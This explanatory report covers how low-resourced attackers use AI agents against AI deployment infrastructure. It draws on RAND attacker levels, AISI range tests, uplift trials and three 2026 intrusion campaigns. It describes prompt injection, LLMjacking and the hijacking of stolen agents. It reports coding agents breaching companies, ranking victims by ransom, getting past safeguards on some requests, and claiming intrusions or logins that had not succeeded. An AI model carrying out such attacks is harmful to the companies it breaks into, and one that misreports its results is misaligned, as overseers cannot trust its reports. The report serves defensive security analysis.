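# How small, poorly resourced attackers use AI against the infrastructure of AI developers and deployers

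## Who counts as a weak attacker, and what there is to attack

Companies that develop or offer artificial intelligence (AI) rely on machines, accounts, software packages, databases and connected applications to run their models and make them available to users. Together these are called AI deployment infrastructure, and outsiders can attack them. Some attackers now use AI themselves. They may ask a chatbot to write or repair code, or they may use an agent, which is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps by running tools and reading the results. The worry about small attackers is that such tools could let one person with little money or skill do work that once needed a trained team. Judging that worry requires some idea of how little money and skill these attackers have, and of what an intruder could find.

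### Five levels of attacker

Several later studies have adopted the grading of attacks in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND. The report covers the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what the following people could carry out.

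| Level and title | People and skill | Time and budget for the operation | What they have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | "a single individual with some limited professional expertise in information security" | several days, up to $1,000 | "no preexisting infrastructure or access to the organization" |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | "a single individual who is broadly capable in information security" | several weeks, up to $10,000 | "preexisting personal cyber infrastructure but no preexisting access to the organization" |
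| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | several months, up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of relevant professions | a year, up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
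| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years, up to $1 billion | state-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

"Infrastructure" here means the servers, tools and accounts an attacker has left over from earlier work. A weakly resourced attacker here is a person or small group with roughly the means of OC1 or OC2.

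RAND's levels classify operations, not the people who run them. OC1 includes many hobbyists, but also experienced hackers when they launch completely untargeted attacks. OC2 likewise includes capable groups when the operation is a low priority for them. A crude intrusion is therefore poor evidence that the intruder is unskilled. A disgruntled employee with no budget, on the other hand, belongs in OC3, because a staff account helps an attacker more than money does.

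RAND matched each level of attacker with a level of security meant to stop it, and estimated how feasible each step towards stealing weights would be for attackers at each level. The definitions of the attacker levels don't refer to weights, so they also apply to other targets. Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reprinted them unchanged. The experts consulted for that study rated several routes as feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, tricking employees and compromising software suppliers. These routes work mainly because of human and process failures by the defender. The ratings are expert judgements about the theft of know-how and aren't based on a count of attacks, but an exposed password is as useful for attacking a chatbot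 as for attacking a research archive.

### Skill, money and time

RAND acknowledges that its scale reduces funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure to a single dimension. This simplification is convenient for planning defences, but it hides the possibility that an AI tool may relieve a shortage of one of these resources and leave the others unchanged.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Technical sophistication means skill with AI models, from typing prompts at the bottom to altering a model's weights near the top. Knowledge of hacking is a separate attribute, so an excellent programmer of AI tools may know almost nothing about breaking into networks.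 The lowest tier for money is under $1,000, and the lowest for time is under a day. An actor can rank high on one attribute and low on another. Zhang's example is a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but deep knowledge and long patience. The taxonomy is a master's project assembled from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and it is useful because it makes analysts specify what a weak attacker lacks.

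For a hobbyist with $200 and a free weekend, a language model can explain an unfamiliar error message and write a script in minutes, which relieves the shortage of skill and part of the shortage of time. But the hobbyist still has to pay for servers, and running an agent for many hours also costs money, so using AI may leave them short of money instead. If they steal a database, they still have to find a buyer.

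The name for the improvement that AI brings to an attacker, compared with what the same attacker could do without it, is uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, look for it in four places: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They work with probability distributions and simulation, but a plain multiplication shows the logic:

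expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, if 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $5,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $50,000 a year. If AI lets them make twice as many attempts, the expected damage doubles, even though none of them has become more skilled. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four quantities mattered most in all nine. The inputs were rough estimates. Human experts estimated the uplift for one type of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

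### Credentials, permissions and privilege escalation

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. Programs usually reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed way for one piece of software to send requests to another. The credential is an API key, a long string of characters sent with every request. The service checks the key but cannot tell who is using it, so anyone who copies the key can use the account until the owner revokes the key, which means telling the service to stop accepting it.

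A credential's permissions determine what its holder can do. One key might only let its holder query a model, while another might let them read stored conversations, create further keys or replace the software. *Least privilege*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, sets out the usual advice that a system should restrict users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access their tasks require. The inclusion of processes matters for agents, because anyone who gains control of an agent also gains whatever permissions its operator has given it.

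Privilege escalation is the move from few permissions to many. IBM's *What is privilege escalation?* explains that attackers start with low-level accounts because these are more numerous than powerful ones and tend to have fewer controls around them. Suppose an intern's account on a company's servers can only submit computing jobs. An intruder takes over the account and finds a flaw that lets a job read the machine administrator's files. One of those files contains the administrator's password, which gives the intruder control of the machine.

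### The layers of AI deployment infrastructure

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a large language model (LLM), such as a chatbot, as a set of software components. These may include a user interface, APIs, databases and modules that process the model's inputs and outputs. A weakness in any component counts as a weakness of the whole system. The infrastructure has about six layers, starting with the hardware and ending with suppliers.

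Computing clusters are the lowest layer of this infrastructure. They are groups of machines with specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic in parallel. A scheduler, such as Kubernetes or SLURM, decides which job runs on which machine. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), an opinion piece mostly about hostile states, warns that an attacker could feed a scheduler false measurements until it overloads the hottest machines, but it cites no case of this happening to an AI cluster. A small attacker has simpler uses for a cluster, such as mining cryptocurrency or running models on computing power that is expensive to rent. The machines may also hold training data, model weights and credentials for other systems.

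Most organisations that use a large model rent one hosted by a provider, which bills each request to the account behind the API key. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the account holder's expense, which is called LLMjacking, and can also sell that access to others. An ordinary key does not give the thief the model's weights, which stay on the provider's machines.

An organisation that rents several models may put a gateway between them and its own applications. The gateway is a program that receives each request, picks a model, attaches the right key and records the cost. It therefore holds keys to several providers and handles the text of questions and answers, which an intruder would otherwise have to collect from separate places. An intruder with enough control could also change the answers on their way back.

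The applications that people use sit above the gateway. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, covering the assistant's role, what it should refuse and which tools it may use. Users normally do not see it. An intruder who can read it learns how the application works, and one who can rewrite it can change the assistant's behaviour towards every user without touching the program's code. Retrieval data are the documents that an application searches for passages to add to the model's input when it receives a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For a company's internal assistant, these may be contracts, client reports or personnel files. They are usually stored in a database, often beside the record of past conversations. An intruder could copy the documents or plant a false passage that the assistant will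 then repeat to employees who trust it.

Prompt injection exploits how these pieces are combined. The model receives the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish an instruction from its operator from a sentence in a document that looks like one. An attacker can therefore, without a password, write instructions into a web page, an email or a file and wait for an application to feed that text to its model. How much the attacker gains again depends on permissions. An assistant that can only answer questions may give a wrong answer, while one that can read a mailbox and send messages may send the mailbox's contents to the attacker. RAND leaves prompt injection off its list of attack routes except where it leads to running code. This is sensible for a study of stolen weights but too narrow for applications that hold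 other people's data.

Developers assemble this software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. A build pipeline then automatically tests, bundles and publishes the result. The pipeline needs credentials to publish, and an intruder who obtains them could release an altered version under a trusted name, which customers would install themselves with their next update. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. A single component can also cause harm by accident. Moia and colleagues recall that a problem with an open-source component of ChatGPT exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details.

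The outermost layer is the vendors that store data, label it, measure website traffic or answer customers for an AI company. Someone who breaks into a vendor gets whatever the AI company has shared with it, and perhaps a login to the AI company's own systems. The AI company may see nothing unusual in its own records, because the break-in happened on the vendor's machines.

An intruder who breaks into one layer can move to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns typically chain several techniques. A key left in a package may give an intruder access to a pipeline that holds the password to a cluster.

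### Access, effect and lasting goal

A reported "breach" can mean one harmless command run on a forgotten server or the theft of a company's client files. RAND faced this ambiguity when it asked experts how likely various attacks were to succeed, so it counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the model weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

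Attackers want many different things from deployment infrastructure, so it helps to ask three questions. Did the attacker gain access, meaning the ability to run code, read data or use an account without permission? What effect followed, such as copied data, consumed computing power or a changed system? And did the attacker achieve a lasting goal, meaning a result they wanted and still had after the defender responded? Server logs can often show whether the attacker gained access, and bills or altered files can often show the effect. Judging whether the attacker achieved a lasting goal requires some knowledge of what the attacker wanted, which victims often have to guess.

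An attacker can gain access and have an effect without achieving a lasting goal. In an invented example, a student finds a small company's API key in a public code repository and connects it to his own chatbot. Within an hour he has run up $400 in charges, and the company notices and revokes the key. He gained access, and the effect was an hour of computing at the company's expense. If he wanted free use of the model for the rest of the year, he did not get it.

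The third answer changes if one detail is different. If the key also let the student read stored conversations, and he wanted a copy of them, he still has that copy after the company revokes the key. If he sold the key at half past two, he keeps the money even though the buyer loses access. Or he may have used the hour to create a second key that the company has not noticed. That would be persistence, an arrangement that lets an attacker keep or regain access after the first entry is closed, and the company would be wrong to think at three o'clock that the incident was over.

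## How much AI adds to a small attacker: the measurements

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and without it. A test in which a language model breaks into a network by itself measures only what the model can do alone. It does not measure how much the model helps a beginner, who may not know what to ask for or may give up when the first attempt fails. An experienced intruder might gain little from the same model, having most of the skills already, or might gain a great deal by directing it well. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 studied the model's ability alone, the uplift to beginners and the uplift to experienced attackers, and figures for the three are easy to confuse.

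### Models working alone

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

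AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) covers ten attempts by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a restricted group. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's publicly available Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. Scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

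A month later AISI had a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

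Neither range had active defenders to watch the network or remove an intruder, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks. In May, it announced that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

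In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues used a real network of about 8,000 machines, the computer science network of a large university. They paid ten penetration testers $2,000 each to look for flaws in it. Penetration testers are professionals who break into systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses. The researchers then set several AI agents the same task, including their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents that run in parallel and a separate module checks their findings. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, and only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work counted.

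| Entrant | Place out of 15 | Findings submitted | Share valid | Cost of the agent's full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | not applicable |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | $944 for 16 hours |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | $291 for 16 hours |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | not given |
| CyAgent, an older research agent, with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | not given |

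The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. The paper's abstract mentions the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a version that came seventh. Either run would fit within the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 operation, though the $59-an-hour run only just.

GPT-5 ranked seventh, eleventh or last, depending on the program that ran it. On Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, it had solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The program mattered much more on a large, untidy network, where an agent has to track many leads for hours. A beginner with a subscription to a good chatbot therefore does not have the equivalent of ARTEMIS, although the team has published its code.

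ARTEMIS reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote console in a browser, but ARTEMIS missed this because it works through text commands. Using text commands did help it get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not open its web page.

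The test ran on a real university network, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Lin and colleagues also caution that they had too few participants and runs for proper statistical tests.

### Open-weight models and the attacker who wants no monitoring

The company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and tighten its safeguards. An attacker can avoid this by downloading the parameters of an open-weight model and running it where the developer can't monitor it. The question is how much ability the attacker loses by switching.

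AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model even when it was new. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan.

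In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap limits how long a developer's safeguards can keep an ability away from people who would misuse it, and so how long defenders have to prepare. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw it or see what anyone does with it, and people can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

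The gap between open-weight and closed models may widen again. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a large jump beyond those. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat that jump on the same schedule. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* describes a later test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run jointly by AISI and its American counterpart. In preliminary results, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

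Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But these prices are for running a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see the requests. To escape monitoring, attackers have to run the model on machines they control. Large models need expensive specialised chips, so an attacker with $1,000 would have to rent such machines or use somebody else's.

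### Novices with and without AI

The direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people but not others and compare their results. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in talent between the groups. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "human uplift studies" for these experiments. It reports that the 16 practitioners interviewed described problems at every stage, and it lists remedies including shared task libraries and fixed versions of the test set-up.

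*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, commissioned by AISI and run at RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI.

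On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced differences of that size. The results are weak evidence that AI helps, but they are not evidence that it is useless, because a trial with fewer than 80 people on each side, further divided by skill, could easily have missed a moderate effect.

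Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people enough basic knowledge or confidence to begin but did not help them equally at every later step. Refusals slowed novices down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues looked for smaller gains. A script kiddie is an attacker with little skill who depends on code written by others, and in this study the code came from mid-2025 language models. They divided eight simple attacks into steps and had experts check that the steps were feasible. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with the AI-written code and some with only the internet. The novices got 0.88 steps further on average with the code than without it (95%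 confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps can detect progress that counting finished attacks would miss, but an attacker who gets one step further without finishing the attack has still failed.

The result also depends on the method of analysis. When Che and colleagues compared the groups task by task and pooled the results, they estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it. The interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which would mean no difference. Among people who worked both with and without the code, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be chance, since people selected for a poor score tend to do better the next time.

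Both experiments used models from 2025, which were soon outdated. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert needs, and tracks the length at which leading models succeed four times out of five. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would have doubled almost twice between August 2025, the date of the newest models in the RAND trial, and May 2026, when the trial's results were published.

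In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave their existing challenges to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using the Claude models available in April 2026. In the earlier tests, people with chatbots had eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Its instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the humans did little except deal with frozen processes.

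Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is a reasonable inference, because a user's lack of skill hardly matters if the agent needs so little guidance. But researchers operated the agent, and nobody repeated the trial with novices, some of whom would not have managed the installation or noticed that a process had frozen. In one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. The retest used newer models and also replaced the chatbot with an agent, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

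### What AI adds to experts

There is less evidence on how much AI helps experts. The technical participants in the RAND trial included people with some cybersecurity background, but the trial was about attackers below expert level. ARTEMIS competed against professionals rather than assisting them.

NeuroGrid was a 72-hour capture-the-flag competition on the training platform Hack The Box, in which players broke into prepared systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text. The organisers analysed 958 human-only teams and 120 that used AI agents under human supervision, on 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts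 elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. Mitchell reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A weak team that solves one challenge instead of none greatly improves its solve rate but adds little to its total output. A strong team may already be able to solve most of the challenges, so it gains by solving them faster. Neither pattern proves what AI caused, because teams entered the contest as human-only or AI-assisted, and those that had set up an agent beforehand may have been more capable or determined from the start.

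In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the ARTEMIS agent hints of varying detail about four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed. With these hints, the agent found each flaw at least once. They infer that it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. An expert could point the agent to promising weaknesses and leave the routine work to it, but a novice could not give such hints. If that holds outside these four cases, a strong attacker may gain more from an agent than a weak one does, even though the agent lets the weak one do something they could not do at all before.

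### From ability to expected damage

A trial measures success at a task, which is only one of the four quantities that Murray and colleagues multiply to estimate yearly damage. They obtain the chance of success by dividing each attack into steps that must all succeed:

chance that the attack succeeds = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2, given step 1 × chance of step 3, given step 2 × …

Suppose an attack has four steps, with chances of success of 80%, 50%, 50% and 25%. The whole attack then succeeds 5% of the time. If AI raises the last figure from 25% to 50%, the total doubles to 10%. If it raises the first from 80% to 95%, the total rises to about 6%. Even impressive-looking help with an easy step therefore adds little compared with what help on the hardest step can add.

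The estimators give a range for each quantity. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the yearly loss each time. This produces one spread of possible losses for a world without useful AI and another for a world in which attackers have the best models of autumn 2025.

Only one of the nine scenarios involves an OC1 attacker. In it, an amateur researches a small company, tricks an employee by email and alters a genuine invoice so that the payment goes to the amateur's account. This scenario showed the largest increase in expected loss from the AI of 2025. The estimators reasoned that models could already write personalised emails and collect information about the recipients.

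In an OC2 scenario that is closer to attacks on AI services, one to three people buy stolen credentials, copy a company's data and threaten to publish it. This scenario had one of the largest increases in the number of attacks in the models, but no increase in the chance that any single attack would succeed. Buying credentials spares attackers the difficult part of the break-in, so AI mostly allows more people to make more attempts.

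Almost all of these results are based on judgement. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift, and nine agreed. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms by an OC3 group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, including the invoice fraud, by playing five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

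In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the same bias affected the invoice fraud scenario, the uplift there is understated. But the simulated experts had to infer that uplift from how well models do on hacking puzzles and software flaws, because the team had no benchmark for deceiving people. Invoice fraud, the scenario with the largest uplift, is therefore also one of those least closely tied to measured ability. The calculation also assumes that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders do not improve in response.

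### Defended AI infrastructure

No one in these experiments was trying to stop the attacker, which probably favours AI agents in particular. An agent can try hundreds of approaches in an hour and needs only one to work, but on a monitored network the tenth failed login may lock the account, and unusual traffic may prompt someone to investigate. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though they note that such tests are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Without such tests, three successes out of ten on an unguarded range can't be reliably converted into a success rate against a company with a security team. Tests of attack alone also leave out any AI the defenders may use.

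The targets also differed from AI infrastructure. AISI simulated company and industrial networks, and Lin and colleagues tested a university's network. None of the experiments was built around a model gateway, a cluster's scheduler or a database of system prompts. Many of the general skills would carry over, since these components run on ordinary servers. But an agent would also have to recognise which files or accounts were valuable, and scores on a simulated company network don't measure that ability.

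Some attacks on AI services need hardly any of the measured skills. A person who finds an exposed API key can use it without completing any of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The relevant measurements for this attack would be how quickly AI helps people find exposed keys and how soon owners revoke them. AISI's agents started with a foothold, so their results don't measure how hard it is for a small attacker to gain one.

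The scoring also ends too early to show whether an attacker would achieve a lasting goal. An agent gets full marks on the range when it controls the network, and ARTEMIS earned its points when the researchers confirmed a flaw.

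## Three small campaigns that relied on AI tools

During 2026, security researchers obtained the working files of several attackers who had used AI against ordinary companies. An amateur broke into at least 14 companies using coding agents, some of which were stolen. A Chinese-speaking operator directed agents at more than 1,200 websites, and a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to target more than 600 firewalls. Unlike the simulated networks in the experiments, these targets had owners who could respond. The cases show how far each attacker got, but they can't be used to measure uplift because there is no comparison without AI.

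### The amateur with stolen agents

In June 2026, OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* described an intruder whom a friend of the researchers had found on a server. The intruder had been attacking other companies from the server and had installed two agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before cleaning the machine, the owner downloaded the intruder's working directory. It contained the tools the intruder and the agents used, along with the agents' full session logs, which included his requests and the models' written reasoning about their next step. OALABS collected more than 1,000 sessions and had Claude write a program to help sort them.

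These logs are unusually direct evidence of who did what. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude Code did almost all of the hacking, and the attacker often gave it only a vague order to look into a target. Claude then worked out which services the target exposed to the internet, searched them for flaws, wrote code to exploit those flaws, checked that it had got in, and collected data and passwords. The agents' safeguards blocked some of his requests but not others.

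OALABS concludes that the agent supplied much of the technical skill the attacker appeared to lack. He made two mistakes that an experienced criminal would be unlikely to make. He asked Claude to help with his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and he later confirmed his home IP address to the agent while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines. These mistakes are stronger evidence of inexperience than a vague order, which a lazy expert might also write.

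He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the best models of the time. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's company range, so an attacker could probably get similar help without any monitoring.

The copy of Claude Code on the server came from a software developer who had been using it to build websites. The attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February he copied everything on it, including the agent, to another machine he controlled. OALABS could reconstruct these events because the attacker used Claude in the break-in and the agent logged what he did. His directory held other stolen Claude installations, which suggests that he routinely took over other people's agents. If a copied installation still carries its owner's login, using it is a form of LLMjacking.

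After each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report on how it had gained access and estimated in dollars what the stolen data might be worth. In one session it ranked several victims by the ransom they might pay. The attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to make money, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything. He could have arranged a sale without mentioning it to an agent, but he had used Claude even for his CV, so he would probably have asked it for help with a buyer too.

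### Over a hundred companies at about $50 each

The operator in the second campaign wrote very little. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report from October 2026, covers the work of Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Fagerland had been searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform. Cairn divides a task among several agents and lets them share results on a common board, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026). Its author says they did not design it for hacking. From about 2 October, Fagerland found some two dozen exposed copies that people were using maliciously, and he could watch the agents at work.

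The most prolific user, who wrote in Chinese, began sending agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. The user's instructions outlined the preferred methods of attack in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. NorForge linked 14 control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to the campaign. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. They looked for a way to run code on a shop's server, then tried to install a small program that would let the user back in. Fagerland believes the user wanted a foothold in shops and payment systems for later use.

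At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application. They searched digital records for related systems, found a control panel that was open to the internet and noticed a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was "not script kiddie stuff".

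His remark is about the agents' technique, and the operator's own skill is unknown. A novice could have found Cairn online and copied a few lines of instructions from someone else, while an expert might have seen no need to write more. The operator had preferred methods and kept many projects running, which suggests some experience. But outsiders can no longer infer much about attackers from the quality of their attacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

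Fagerland estimated that the agents had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $50 for each successful intrusion. That includes the tokens they spent on sites where they failed. Two averages from NorForge's report, which iXBT also gives, lead to the same result:

cost per intrusion = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed = $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

The $5 figure is the average cost of a task, including failed and abandoned ones. The 10% figure is the average success rate across the groups Fagerland studied, whose tasks differed. In this campaign alone, 100 successes at 1,200 sites would be a success rate of about 8%.

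The price of the model probably explains part of the low cost. A label in the operator's files led Fagerland to infer that the agents combined the Claude Code program with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* adds that the $50 figure is an estimate. The estimate leaves out server costs and the operator's time. It also depends on what counts as a success. If half of the reported intrusions had failed, each successful one would have cost $100.

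Even so, the whole campaign's model costs were small enough to fit within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation. An OC1 attacker with $1,000 could expect about 20 intrusions at $50 each, though whether they would be worth the money depends on how much the attacker could earn from access to a shop's website.

Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* reports that a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours of autonomous work by the agents. A hundred such intrusions add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks, yet the campaign lasted only about three weeks. The agents must therefore have been working on at least four sites at once on average, not counting the sites where they failed.

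NorForge did not name the victims, but Reuters identified some of them from the Cairn records and asked them for comment. Farm machinery maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". Home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had hit a standalone site with only product support information and that the threat had been contained. Engine manufacturer Cummins said it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor runs for it. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies did not respond.

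Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents had taken. The total of more than 100 therefore rests largely on the operator's own records, and agents sometimes report successes they have not had, as ARTEMIS did with its failed logins. The companies' statements support the claim that the agents got into some corporate websites, but not that they reached payment systems or anything else of much value.

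### More than 600 firewalls

The attack on FortiGate devices took place earlier in the year, and the attacker did more of the work. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls can also let employees connect from outside. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's threat intelligence team, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Some organisations had several, so there were fewer victims than devices.

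The attacker got into the firewalls by trying commonly reused passwords on the administrators' login pages, which the owners had left open to the internet and protected with only a password. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker then copied the firewalls' configuration files, which contain recoverable passwords and a description of the internal network, and used scripts written with AI to decode and sort them.

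The attacker then used the passwords to enter internal networks, and in several organisations copied the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before encrypting a victim's files, because a company that can restore its data has less reason to pay a ransom. Amazon describes no ransom demand, but suspects a financial motive because the attacker chose targets indiscriminately.

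Amazon judged the attacker's own technical ability to be low to medium. The attacker, probably one person or a small group, could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks. But they could not build custom attack programs, work out why an attack had failed or improvise when the usual approach did not work.

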